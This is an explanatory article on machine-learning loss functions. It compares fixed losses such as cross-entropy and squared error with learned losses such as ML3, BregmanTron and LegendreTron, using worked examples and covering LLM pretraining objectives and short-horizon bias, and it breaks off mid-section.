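# Learned loss functions and the specification of training objectives

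## What a loss function does and what it means to learn one

A loss function turns the output of a machine-learning system, usually together with the right answer, into a single number. Training adjusts the system to make that number smaller. Most systems use one of a few formulas that people wrote long before the system existed, but some researchers now try to learn the loss itself from data, from people's judgements, or by searching over formulas.

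### Training by gradient descent

Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, predict monthly rent from floor area using data from six flats near Beihang University in Beijing. They use a straight line, ŷ = wx + b, where x is the area in square metres and ŷ is the predicted rent in yuan. The line is the learner, or the model being trained. Training changes only its parameters, w and b; a large neural network has billions of parameters. The best-fitting values are w = 82.6 and b = 228.4, so the predicted rent for a 20-square-metre flat is about 1,880 yuan a month.

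"Best-fitting" means nothing until someone decides how to score a miss. For predicting quantities the usual choice is mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is the right answer for example i, and ŷᵢ is the prediction. Because each miss is squared, large misses dominate the loss. The fitted line predicts a rent of 6,671 yuan for the 78-square-metre flat, which really rented for 6,600, and 4,524 yuan for the 52-square-metre flat, which really rented for 3,800. The miss on the smaller flat is about ten times as large and adds about a hundred times as much to the loss.

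For a straight line, algebra finds the minimum in one go. Neural networks allow no such shortcut, as Wang and Ji point out, so training has to proceed by repeated small corrections. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope:

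θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

In this formula, θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L(θ) for the gradient, and α for the step size (often called the learning rate), a small positive number the engineer picks.

We can see this on the six rents by holding b at zero and starting from w = 0, where every predicted rent is zero. The slope of the mean squared error with respect to w is then −625,800, so with a step size of 0.0001 the first step takes w to 62.6. The second takes it to 79.8, and later steps settle near 86.3, the best value when b is zero. With a step size of 0.0003, the first step takes w to 188 and the second to −33, and the swings keep growing. Multiplying the loss by three has the same effect on plain gradient descent as multiplying the step size by three, which makes some claims about learned losses hard to assess.

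### One mistake under two losses

Many tasks ask for a category instead of a quantity. For these the standard choice, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), is cross-entropy. Take a yes-or-no question, let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives to yes. The cross-entropy on that example is

CE = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

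and the training loss is the average over all examples. Only one of the two terms survives in any given case. If the answer is yes, the loss is simply −ln p, and with more than two categories it is minus the logarithm of whatever probability the classifier gave to the right one. The logarithm, as Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, explains, penalises confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.5 on the right answer costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and the cost grows without limit as p approaches zero. Squared error on the same example, (1 − p)², can never exceed 1.

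What matters for training is the slope, though, and here the difference is larger than the costs suggest. A classifier of this type does not produce p directly. It produces a raw score z, which can be any number, and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes that score into the range between 0 and 1. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which is close to zero at both ends of the range. Now suppose that the right answer is 1 and the classifier gives it probability 0.01. Multiplying the slope of each loss by the slope of the logistic function gives the gradient with respect to the raw score:

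Squared error: −2(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = −2 × 0.99 × 0.0099 ≈ −0.02

Cross-entropy: −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p) = −0.99

Cross-entropy's correction for this mistake is therefore about fifty times larger than squared error's. The 1/p in its derivative cancels the factor that makes the logistic curve flat, and squared error has no term that does this.

The number fifty means little by itself because it depends on how the losses are scaled. An engineer could multiply the step size by fifty, and LibreTexts' *The cross-entropy cost function*, which works through the same derivation, puts a factor of one half in front of squared error, which would turn the fifty into a hundred. Comparing a bad mistake with a mild one within each loss gives the same result at any scale.

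| Probability given to the right answer | Gradient under cross-entropy | Gradient under squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.250 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.018 |

Cross-entropy gives a badly wrong classifier twice the correction it gives an undecided one, while squared error gives it only about a thirteenth as much as an undecided one, roughly what it would get if it were nearly right. No single step size can fix this. LibreTexts shows the effect with one artificial neuron that should output 0 but starts at 0.98. Its parameters hardly change during the first 150 passes over the data with squared error, but it starts learning immediately with cross-entropy, even with a step size thirty times smaller.

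Both losses are smallest at p = 1, and both are proper losses, meaning that a learner minimises their expected value by reporting the true probabilities. In this example, they differ in how the learner reaches that minimum. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a loss has to encode the goal of the system and produce a surface that gradient descent can get down, and that these two requirements often conflict. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is often what people want from a classifier. But a tiny change in a parameter usually changes no answers, so the slope of accuracy is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it to improve the parameters. Cross-entropy serves as a substitute, but in a small example that Raymond plots, the parameter value that minimises cross-entropy differs from the one that minimises the error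 rate.

Raymond argues for learning a loss because engineers choose from only a handful of the vast number of possible formulas, and those formulas were meant for very broad classes of problems, while the engineer has only one problem to solve. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since a formula that serves a broad class may still be close to the best for most problems in it. We therefore need experiments to tell whether a learned loss does better.

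### Some words from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, and after each action receives a number, called the reward, rather than a right answer to compare with. The policy is the rule the program uses to pick an action in a given situation. The return is the sum of rewards over time, and the goal of training, as described in *Comparative Analysis of Parameterized Action Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), is to make the expected return as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

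Reinforcement learning methods commonly train one model, the actor, using the output of another, the critic. The actor represents the policy and chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much return to expect from a situation or an action. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the actor uses the critic's feedback to improve its policy. The critic learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards and situations that follow. Suppose it predicted a return of 5, and the action brought a reward of 1 and led to a situation for which the critic's discounted prediction is 3. These add up to 4, so the original prediction was too high by 1, and training adjusts the critic to reduce the square of that gap.

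### The inner loop and the outer loop

A learned loss has parameters of its own, which means that something must train them. Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, describe the arrangement most clearly. Write M for the learned loss and φ for its parameters. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent on the learner, with M in the place where a fixed formula would normally stand:

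θ′ = θ − α ∇M(y, ŷ), with slopes taken with respect to θ

The outer loop then measures how well the updated learner does and changes φ accordingly. For this it needs a second loss T, the task loss, which is a hand-written measure such as mean squared error:

φ′ = φ − η ∇T(y, ŷ′), with slopes taken with respect to φ

Here ŷ′ is the learner's prediction after its update, and η is a second step size. T depends on φ, although φ does not appear in its formula, because a different φ would have moved the learner to a different θ′, which would have made different predictions. The chain rule gives the slope of T with respect to φ by working backwards through the inner step.

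In a toy example, the learner is a single number θ that starts at 0 and should reach 1, the learned loss is φ(1 − θ)² with φ starting at 1, and the inner step size is 0.1. One inner step moves θ to 0.2φ, which is 0.2. The task loss, (1 − θ)², is then 0.64, and its slope with respect to φ is −0.32, so the outer loop raises φ. If the outer loop repeats this with θ starting at 0 each time, φ settles at 5, where one inner step takes θ exactly to 1. Learning φ here only increases the effective step size. Bechtle and colleagues use a small neural network as M, so their learned loss can change in shape as well as scale, but how much of the benefit comes from shape is disputed.

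Methods also differ in how they time the two loops. Bechtle and colleagues update φ after every inner step, which they found to work better than waiting for several. Once the outer loop has finished, they discard the task loss and train new learners on M alone. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023) instead alternates between updating the loss and updating the learner throughout training, so the learner faces a slightly different loss at each step. Both schemes need the task loss because it is the only thing that connects M to the intended task. Raymond notes that researchers typically use cross-entropy as the task loss for classification and mean squared error for regression, so these familiar formulas are still used, but to evaluate the learned loss rather than to train the learner directly.

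The general idea of learning how to learn is much older than this work. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis proposed applying evolution to learning procedures, and from 1990 Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and a colleague optimised the rule by which a neural network changes its connections. Neither project focused specifically on learning the loss function.

### What teaches the loss

The phrase "learned loss" covers methods that have little in common. It helps to distinguish them by what the loss is learned from.

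In the two-loop arrangement above, the loss is learned from the results of training with it. A loss is good if learners trained on it perform well, as measured by a hand-written task loss in the outer loop.

A loss can also come from a critic that learns to predict a hidden score. *Learning to Learn* (Sung, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) recasts ordinary supervised learning as a game with one move. The learner guesses an answer for an input, and the environment returns a reward equal to minus the true loss, without revealing the formula or the right answer. The critic learns to predict this reward, and the learner adjusts its guesses to raise the critic's prediction. The critic is trained only to predict accurately, regardless of how well the learner performs. A hand-written measure still generates the scores that the critic learns to predict. Sung and colleagues concede that using a critic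 only makes learning less efficient on a single task; their meta-critic is meant to be useful for supervising many tasks.

A third possibility is to search over formulas. A program assembles candidate losses from pieces such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, trains a learner on each for a while, and keeps and modifies the candidates whose learners score best on a measure that is again hand-written. Evolutionary searches of this type do not need the slope of the score, so, as Raymond observes, they can use accuracy itself as the measure in the outer loop. They take a lot of computation, because every candidate requires at least a partial training run.

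Finally, people can teach the loss through examples and judgements. This is attractive when nobody knows how to write the measure down, as with a helpful answer or a considerate way of driving. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Bechtle and colleagues took inspiration from it, but they say their method differs because it relies on a task loss instead of demonstrations. A reward model, which is a critic trained on human or AI judgements of which outputs are better, also needs no task loss. Fitting one does take a formula, often cross-entropy, but that formula measures agreement with the judges and doesn't describe the task.

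Only this last approach removes the hand-written measure of success. While that measure remains, a learned loss can at most provide a better way to reach a goal someone has already specified. It inherits any fault in the specification, but anyone can check the trained learner against the measure. When human judgements replace the measure, the goal itself comes from data, and there is no separate formula to reveal errors in those judgements.

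## The case for a fixed loss whose best answer is known in advance

People can work out which answer minimises a hand-written loss before any training starts. This is the best argument for keeping such losses, and the derivation takes only a few lines for the two most common ones.

### Where the expected loss is lowest

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether borrowers will repay, and that 70% of the borrowers with a certain record do. The learner sees only the record, so it can't tell which of these people will default. The best it can do is report a sensible probability. Let q be the true probability of a yes (here 0.7) and p the probability that the learner reports. Over many such borrowers the average cross-entropy is

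−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at p = q. For squared error the same average can be rearranged without any calculus:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q.

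Absolute error, the plain distance between the report and the answer, looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

which is a straight line in p. With q = 0.7 it equals 0.7 − 0.4p and keeps falling until p reaches 1. Absolute error thus pushes the learner to report certainty about something that fails to happen three times in ten.

| Report p, when the true probability is 0.7 | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
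|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

### Guarantees that come before training

Cross-entropy and squared error are proper losses, but absolute error is not. Statisticians usually call proper losses "proper scoring rules" and often count a higher score as better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) remarks that "loss functions" would perhaps be the more fitting name when lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper rule strictly proper if the true distribution does better on average than any other forecast.

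There are infinitely many strictly proper losses, and for yes-or-no questions a simple recipe produces them. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, take it from earlier statistical work. Choose any positive function w(p). Let the slope of the loss be −w(p)(1 − p) when the answer is yes and w(p)p when it is no. The expected slope is then

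−q w(p)(1 − p) + (1 − q) w(p)p = w(p)(p − q)

which changes sign at p = q whatever w is. Squared error has w = 2 everywhere, while cross-entropy has w = 1/[p(1 − p)], which grows near 0 and 1. The function w sets how much a small error matters at each probability. If the learner could match every q exactly, the choice of w would not affect the final answer. Real learners can't, and then w influences which errors remain. This is why cross-entropy and the error rate could have different minima in Raymond's small example.

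A classifier that only has to say yes or no needs less than a true probability. It needs a raw score on the correct side of zero. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which losses ensure this. They write the answer as +1 or −1 and multiply it by the score. The product, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss is some function φ of the margin. If yes has probability q, then a score of α has an expected loss of

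qφ(α) + (1 − q)φ(−α)

A loss φ is classification-calibrated if, for every q except one half, the lowest expected loss the learner can reach is higher when its score must be zero or have the wrong sign.

There is a quick test for convex losses, meaning those whose graph never bends downwards. The loss must have a single well-defined slope at a margin of zero, and that slope must be negative. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a plausible loss that fails, in which φ is e^(−2α) for margins up to zero and e^(−α) above zero. This loss is convex and always falls as the margin grows, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. When q is between one third and two thirds, its expected value is lowest at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither class. An engineer could easily write such a loss, but could also reject it using only pen and paper.

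Their main theorem also limits how far a classifier's error rate can be from the lowest achievable, given how far its expected loss is from the minimum. With the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), a classifier whose expected loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an error rate within 0.01 of the lowest achievable. With the squared hinge loss, the same gap only guarantees an error rate within 0.1.

Absolute error shows that classification calibration is weaker than properness. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, absolute error is half of what Bartlett and colleagues call the sigmoid loss. They prove that this loss is classification-calibrated even though no finite score minimises it. Training on it would push a learner towards the right category but a worthless probability.

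These results are limited to averages over a whole population and learners that can represent any function. They locate the minimum but don't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. Squared error on a logistic output, for example, is proper but gives very little gradient when the model is confidently wrong. A loss that is itself a neural network usually lacks even these limited guarantees. Nock and Menon (2020), in *Supervised Learning*, object that most earlier work on learning losses ignored properness and so risked fitting a loss whose best answers are unknown and exclude the true probabilities. One could find the minimum of a learned loss by plotting it for a single yes-or-no output, but this is much harder with thousands of categories, and the check would have to be repeated whenever the loss changed.

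### A formula people can read

A fixed loss also helps engineers find faults, because they can calculate reference values from its formula. For example, a language model that spreads its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has a cross-entropy of ln 128,000, or about 11.8. If a new model with that vocabulary starts at 30, the engineer knows to look for a fault in the code or in the starting parameters. A learned loss has no such reference point, because its scale depends on its own training.

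Two laboratories that use the same test text and vocabulary can compare their models' cross-entropies directly. If each had learned its own loss, they would need a third measure to compare the models, and that measure would probably be a fixed formula.

A fixed loss also gives the same outputs the same value throughout training, so a lower loss on the same data means that the learner has changed. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* updates the loss alongside the learner, so a lower value could come from a change in either. A learner can still exploit gaps between a fixed formula and what people want, but the formula doesn't change while people look for those gaps.

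### When the formula stands in for another goal

Critics of fixed losses can accept all of this and reply that the true probability is often not what anyone wanted. A search engine, for example, has to place relevant pages above irrelevant ones. Suppose one model gives two relevant pages probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and an irrelevant page 0.39. It orders the pages correctly, and its average cross-entropy is 0.77. Another model gives the relevant pages 0.95 and 0.40 and the irrelevant page 0.45. Its average cross-entropy is lower, at 0.52, but it places the irrelevant page above a relevant one.

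Squared error works poorly when a question has several good answers. Suppose a program is sharpening a blurred photograph, and a pixel could equally well be black (0) or white (1). The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 0.5, a grey that appears in neither plausible picture. Over a whole image, such averages look like blur. Squared error is proper for yes-or-no questions because the mean minimizes it, and the mean of zeros and ones is a correct probability, but the mean of two sharp pictures is usually a bad picture.

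Plaud and colleagues study a third mismatch, in which a later calculation uses the model's probability. To estimate the effect of a medical treatment from records, a statistician can weight each treated patient by 1/p, where p is the estimated probability that such a patient would get the treatment. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model reports 0.02, the weight drops from 100 to 50. If the true probability is 0.50 and the model reports 0.51, the weight hardly changes. Cross-entropy penalizes the first error about 16 times as much as the second, but in the bound that Plaud and colleagues derive for the error of the final estimate, the first counts about ten thousand times as much.

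Engineers have long repaired such mismatches by hand. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is now the probability given to the right answer, by (1 − p)^γ, with γ often set to 2. Easy examples then contribute very little, which helps when they far outnumber the hard ones. But focal loss is not proper. With γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.7, its expected value is lowest at a report of about 0.58, so the model picks the right category but with too little confidence.

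PolyLoss begins by writing cross-entropy as a series:

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

It then lets the engineer change the coefficients. The simplest version changes only the first, and since 1 − p is the absolute error, raising that coefficient encourages overconfidence. If it goes from 1 to 2, the learner does best by reporting about 0.77 when the true probability is 0.7. Label smoothing, another common repair, keeps the formula but makes the target labels less certain. These side effects may be acceptable to someone who only needs a category, and anyone can calculate them in advance.

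The repair by Plaud and colleagues keeps properness. They first bound the error of the treatment estimate by an expression in the true and the reported probability. They then measure how sharply this expression curves upwards as the report leaves the truth, and use that curvature as the weight function:

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³

The recipe given earlier turns w into a loss. With an ordinary logistic output, the gradients of this loss would explode near 0 and 1, so the paper also derives a matching output function. With that function, the gradient with respect to the raw score is p − y.

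They tested the result on a benchmark with real patient-style records (4,802 observations with 58 features each) and simulated treatments and outcomes, so that the true effect was known. The benchmark simulates the data in 32 ways, and they used three estimators of the effect, giving 96 comparisons with ordinary cross-entropy. The tailored loss gave a smaller error in 95 of them with a neural network and in 62 with gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. The gains were largest where many true probabilities lay near 0 or 1, as expected from the derivation. However, the loss matches the goal only locally, and the output function may not have a simple formula in other tasks.

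This result supports both sides. It confirms that cross-entropy can be a poor substitute for the real goal, but Plaud and colleagues derived their loss, with a proof, rather than learning it from data. The critics' argument is strongest where nobody can derive such a loss, as with judging how an image looks.

### Learning only among proper losses

One compromise is to learn the loss from data but allow only proper losses. Nock and Menon do this through the link between raw scores and probabilities. For cross-entropy, using the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities makes the gradient with respect to the raw score p − y. Every other differentiable, strictly proper loss also has a function that gives this gradient, and that function determines the loss up to a constant. An algorithm can therefore learn an increasing function from scores to probabilities, and any such function it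 finds corresponds to a proper loss.

Nock and Menon's algorithm, BregmanTron, alternates between updating the classifier and updating the curve that maps its scores to probabilities. The curve starts as a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. In each round, the algorithm first takes a gradient step on the classifier's parameters, using the loss that belongs to the current curve. It then sorts the training examples by their new scores and finds the probabilities closest to the old ones that rise with the score at a rate between two set limits. It joins these points with straight lines to form the next curve. Nock and Menon prove that the loss keeps falling as long as the curve doesn't change too much in one round and the current fit leaves enough room for improvement.

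The results are modest and give little reason to switch from logistic regression (a linear classifier with a logistic output and cross-entropy). Nock and Menon measured the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On artificial data, BregmanTron reached 92.3%, against 92.2% for logistic regression. It did slightly worse at telling handwritten zeros from eights (99.7% against 99.9%) and on a set of clothing pictures (97.9% against 98.5%). The artificial data suited logistic regression exactly, so matching it there without being given the right curve is a fair achievement.

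In another experiment, BregmanTron learned a loss while separating T-shirts from shirts, and a new classifier then used that loss to separate pullovers from coats. That classifier scored 0.879, the same as running BregmanTron directly on the new task, while logistic regression scored 0.877. This suggests that proper losses can transfer without much harm, but a 0.002 lead over logistic regression on one pair of tasks is little evidence of a benefit.

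*LegendreTron* (Lam, Walder and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many categories. It replaces the single rising curve with a neural network followed by a fixed function that turns any list of scores into probabilities. The network's structure keeps the whole mapping consistent with a proper loss. On the clothing pictures from Nock and Menon's test, this raised the score to 99.2%. In their tests on 15 other datasets, with 20 random splits each, LegendreTron beat the multi-category version of logistic regression in most cases, including on every dataset with more than ten categories. It tied on three small datasets and lost on one about DNA. For a dataset with 1,000 categories, training took four hours instead of 45 minutes.

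It isn't clear that the learned loss causes LegendreTron's gain. The method trains the classifier and the added network together by minimising ordinary cross-entropy on the final probabilities, so it could equally be described as cross-entropy with a more flexible output layer. Lam and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra capacity. When they replaced the linear classifier with a small image-recognition network, which is already flexible, the advantage shrank to between 0.08 and 0.19 percentage points of accuracy on three image sets.

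### The loss behind large language models

Large language models are the most expensive learning systems to train, so their developers have a strong reason to look for a better loss. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is cross-entropy averaged over the text, with the token that came next as the right answer. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes pretraining in these terms, and *PretrainRL* (2026) calls next-token prediction the predominant objective. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the choice has stayed "remarkably consistent across most major models". The detailed evidence comes mainly from open-weight models, whose developers publish their recipes.

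Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that cross-entropy is local, meaning it depends only on the probability of what occurred. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper loss with this property. The Brier score, which is squared error over the whole list of probabilities, also depends on the probability of every outcome that did not occur. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token passages, too many to compute a Brier score over. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the logarithm of a passage's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

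Recent changes to pretraining mostly add to this loss. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the most common addition, extra output layers that predict tokens further ahead. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight family, has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. It predicted one extra token at each position, and the loss for that prediction was weighted 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 near the end. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) writes the version from an earlier DeepSeek model as a weighted sum of cross-entropies and lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that adopted the design.

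Other papers change the target more radically. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) trains a model to predict the next "concept", a learned unit that stands for a stretch of text, but keeps the next-token loss as the first term of its total loss. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) first trains the model to predict whole groups of tokens, also with cross-entropy, and then returns to single tokens. Both change the target much more than the rule for scoring a token prediction.

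Cross-entropy has direct rivals. Shao and colleagues applied the Brier score one token at a time, which keeps the list of possibilities short enough to score, and proved that the true probabilities for whole passages still give the best expected score. They report that changing only the loss substantially improved translation and summarisation. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to an unusual type of language model that generates text through continuous vectors. Both rivals are also fixed, hand-written formulas, and neither has replaced cross-entropy.

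Cross-entropy's dominance doesn't prove that it is the best possible loss, because rivals are so expensive to test. Because of the cost of pretraining, Shao and colleagues changed the loss for two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, only in a later training stage that used 52,000 example instructions. Even if a new loss looks good at that scale, someone must still be willing to risk using it in a run over trillions of tokens, and cross-entropy has already been used in many such runs.

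## The case for a loss learned from the training it produces

A proper loss guarantees which answer minimises it, but not how close a particular learner gets to that answer with the data and training steps it has. Two losses minimised by the same answer can still produce very different learners. For example, cross-entropy and squared error train a learner differently after a confident mistake. Supporters of learned losses conclude that losses should be judged by the results of training.

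A loss chosen this way is useful only if it works on tasks and learners other than the ones used to tune it. It also has to work over a full training run, even though the outer loop can usually cover only a few steps.

### From the learner's result back to the loss

In ML3, the method of Bechtle and colleagues, the loss is a small neural network. For regression, it takes the right answer y and the prediction ŷ and outputs a single number. It has two hidden layers of 40 units each, or about 1,800 parameters if y and ŷ are single numbers. These parameters start at random, so the first learners train on a loss unrelated to the task.

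Each round begins with a new learner whose parameters θ are also random. The slope for its inner step is a product:

∂M/∂θ = ∂M/∂ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂θ

The loss network controls only ∂M/∂ŷ, which sets the strength and direction of the push on each prediction. The learner's structure then determines how that push changes its parameters.

After that step, the outer loop traces the task loss T back through the updated learner's predictions ŷ′ to φ, the parameters of the loss network:

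∂T/∂φ = ∂T/∂ŷ′ × ∂ŷ′/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂φ, where ∂θ′/∂φ = −α ∂²M/∂φ∂θ

The mixed second derivative at the end measures how the gradient for each of the learner's parameters changes with a parameter of the loss. Standard software can compute it automatically.

In the earlier one-parameter example, where the learned loss is φ(1 − θ)² and φ starts at 1, the task loss has a slope of −1.6 with respect to θ′, and θ′ has a slope of 0.2 with respect to φ. Their product, −0.32, is the slope of the task loss with respect to φ, so the outer loop raises φ. Once φ reaches 5, the learner would also reach any other target in one step, so this learned loss transfers perfectly to new tasks. But plain squared error with a step size of 0.5 would do the same.

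A loss network can do more than multiply the loss by a constant, because it can enlarge the corrections to some predictions more than others. For example, it could enlarge only the corrections for confident mistakes, which squared error makes too small on a logistic output.

### Experiments on curves, digits and robots

In a 2019 regression test, Bechtle and colleagues trained a loss on 100 points from one sine curve. They then froze it and used it to train new learners on ten other sine curves, with amplitudes between 0.2 and 5 and different horizontal shifts. These learners improved faster than learners trained on mean squared error. Learners trained to tell pairs of digits apart also improved faster with a learned loss than with cross-entropy. However, the step size was 0.001 for both the learned and the standard losses, and Bechtle and colleagues did not look for a better one for the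 standard losses. Some or all of the advantage could therefore come from scale, as in the one-parameter example.

The robot experiments have a similar weakness. In one of them, a simulated point or a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. The loss network learned from targets on one side of the plane and still worked for targets on the other. Learners trained on it got close to the target faster than learners trained directly on the distance. But in this experiment the network produced a step size as well as a loss, and the learners trained on the distance had no learned step size.

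Training directly on the distance also required a model of how the robot moves, because the gradients had to pass through it. Once the outer loop had finished, the learned loss no longer needed such a model, which is a practical advantage that a better step size would not provide. Bechtle and colleagues suggest that the loss network had come to represent the model's gradients implicitly.

In the most impressive result, learners trained on the learned loss needed about a fifth as many samples to reach 80% of task performance as learners trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. The two tasks were moving an arm to a target and making a four-legged robot run to one, both without a model of the robot. The comparison begins after the outer loop has finished, so it leaves out the experience used to learn the loss. Leaving that out makes sense only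 if many new tasks will share the loss.

Bechtle and colleagues also learned a loss using a two-layer policy network, then used it to train networks with other numbers of layers. Performance varied much less between these networks than between tasks. The loss can transfer this way because the loss network receives the learner's outputs and never its parameters. Methods that learn good starting parameters can't easily do this, because those parameters fit only one network design.

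### Giving the outer loop extra information

The outer loop can use information that will be missing when the learned loss is later used. Bechtle and colleagues call this "shaping". It is the strongest part of their case because no choice of step size could have the same effect.

Their simplest example is a learner that has to find the frequency of a sine wave. It predicts sin(ωx) for x between −1 and 1, and ω is its only parameter. Mean squared error works poorly here. If the true frequency is 20, the error is about 0.90 at ω = 12.5, rises to about 1.2 at ω = 15, and then falls to zero at ω = 20. A learner that starts near 12 would settle at 12.5, because any small move from there increases the error.

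In the outer loop, Bechtle and colleagues replaced the usual task loss with (ω − ν)², where ν is the true frequency. The loss network still received only the right answers and the predictions, but it learned a loss that is convex in ω, with its minimum at the true frequency. When the outer loop used mean squared error instead, the learned loss left learners stuck in local minima.

A robotics test applied the idea to a harder problem, predicting the torques that give a robot arm's joints a desired acceleration. To do this, the learner estimated the arm's inertia matrix, which describes how hard each joint is to accelerate. The simulator provides the true matrix, so the outer loop could compare the estimate with it directly. The shaped loss gave the best predictions on new movements of a two-jointed arm and a simulated seven-jointed Sawyer arm.

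Without shaping, the learned loss performed worst on the two-jointed arm (the Reacher task), behind plain mean squared error. Bechtle and colleagues explain that a task loss based only on torques contained too little information to learn a useful loss from. On the Sawyer arm, training with the unshaped loss was faster than with mean squared error but reached the same accuracy. A loss learned from results can therefore do worse than a standard one, even on the kind of task it was trained for.

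Shaping also helped with a classic control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a steep hill. The car must first back away from the goal to gain speed, so always reducing the distance to the goal fails. Bechtle and colleagues gave the outer loop intermediate goals, and the resulting loss got the car up the hill after a few updates. A loss learned without these goals failed, as did a standard method for planning trajectories. But the intermediate goals came from people who already knew how to solve the problem, and shaping can only transfer such knowledge to the loss.

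### Short-horizon bias

An outer loop that tests a loss after a few steps favours whatever helps in those few steps. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this can ruin a long training run. They studied step sizes and momentum (a setting that carries part of each step into the next) rather than losses, but a learned loss can also change the effective step size.

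Suppose a learner has two parameters, a and b, and the loss is a²/2 + b²/200. It starts at a = 0 and b = 10, where the loss is 0.50. Noise in the data adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to every measured slope for a. On average, a first step of size α adds α²/2 to the loss through a and removes about α/100 through b, so the best size for a single step is α = 0.01. Taking 1,000 steps of that size lowers the loss only to 0.41.

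With a much larger step size of 1, b is almost zero after 900 steps, but the noise in a keeps the loss at about 0.50, where it began. If the step size then drops to 0.1 for the last 100 steps, the noise has less effect and the loss falls to 0.03. An outer loop with a short horizon would have rejected the large step size long before the loss fell.

Wu and colleagues analysed the same effect in a problem with 1,000 parameters and 250 steps. Choosing the best step size and momentum for each next step gave a final expected loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for a single fixed setting and 4.25 for a schedule tuned for the whole run. Without noise, the step-by-step choice was as good as the tuned schedule. They also proved that, for plain gradient descent, the step-by-step choice is optimal when curvature and noise are equal in all directions. The bias therefore arises only with both noise and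 uneven curvature, and training a neural network usually involves both.

They then tuned step-size schedules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for the first 100 gave a training loss more than a thousand times larger than one tuned for all 20,000. The difference in error rate was less drastic, though the network with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained. Reusing the same batch of data to remove noise from the outer loop led to step sizes so large that training became unstable.

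These results matter for learned losses because, as Wu and colleagues warn, a learned training method can contain a step-size schedule without an explicit step size. A loss network can produce such a schedule by flattening its slopes as the errors shrink. ML3 is exposed to this problem because it updates the loss after every inner step. Each learner takes several steps before a new one replaces it, so the loss is also updated at later stages of training, but each update is based on only one step.

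The bias doesn't arise when the real run is as short as the test run, as in few-shot learning, where a learner has only a handful of examples and takes a few steps. Wu and colleagues also suggest that larger batches, which reduce the noise, or methods that even out the curvature could make short horizons safe.

### The cost of a longer horizon

The obvious remedy is to let the learner take many steps before judging the loss. Differentiating through all of them is called unrolling. Let P be the table of slopes ∂θ/∂φ, which records how each parameter of the learner depends on each parameter of the loss. After one more inner step, it becomes

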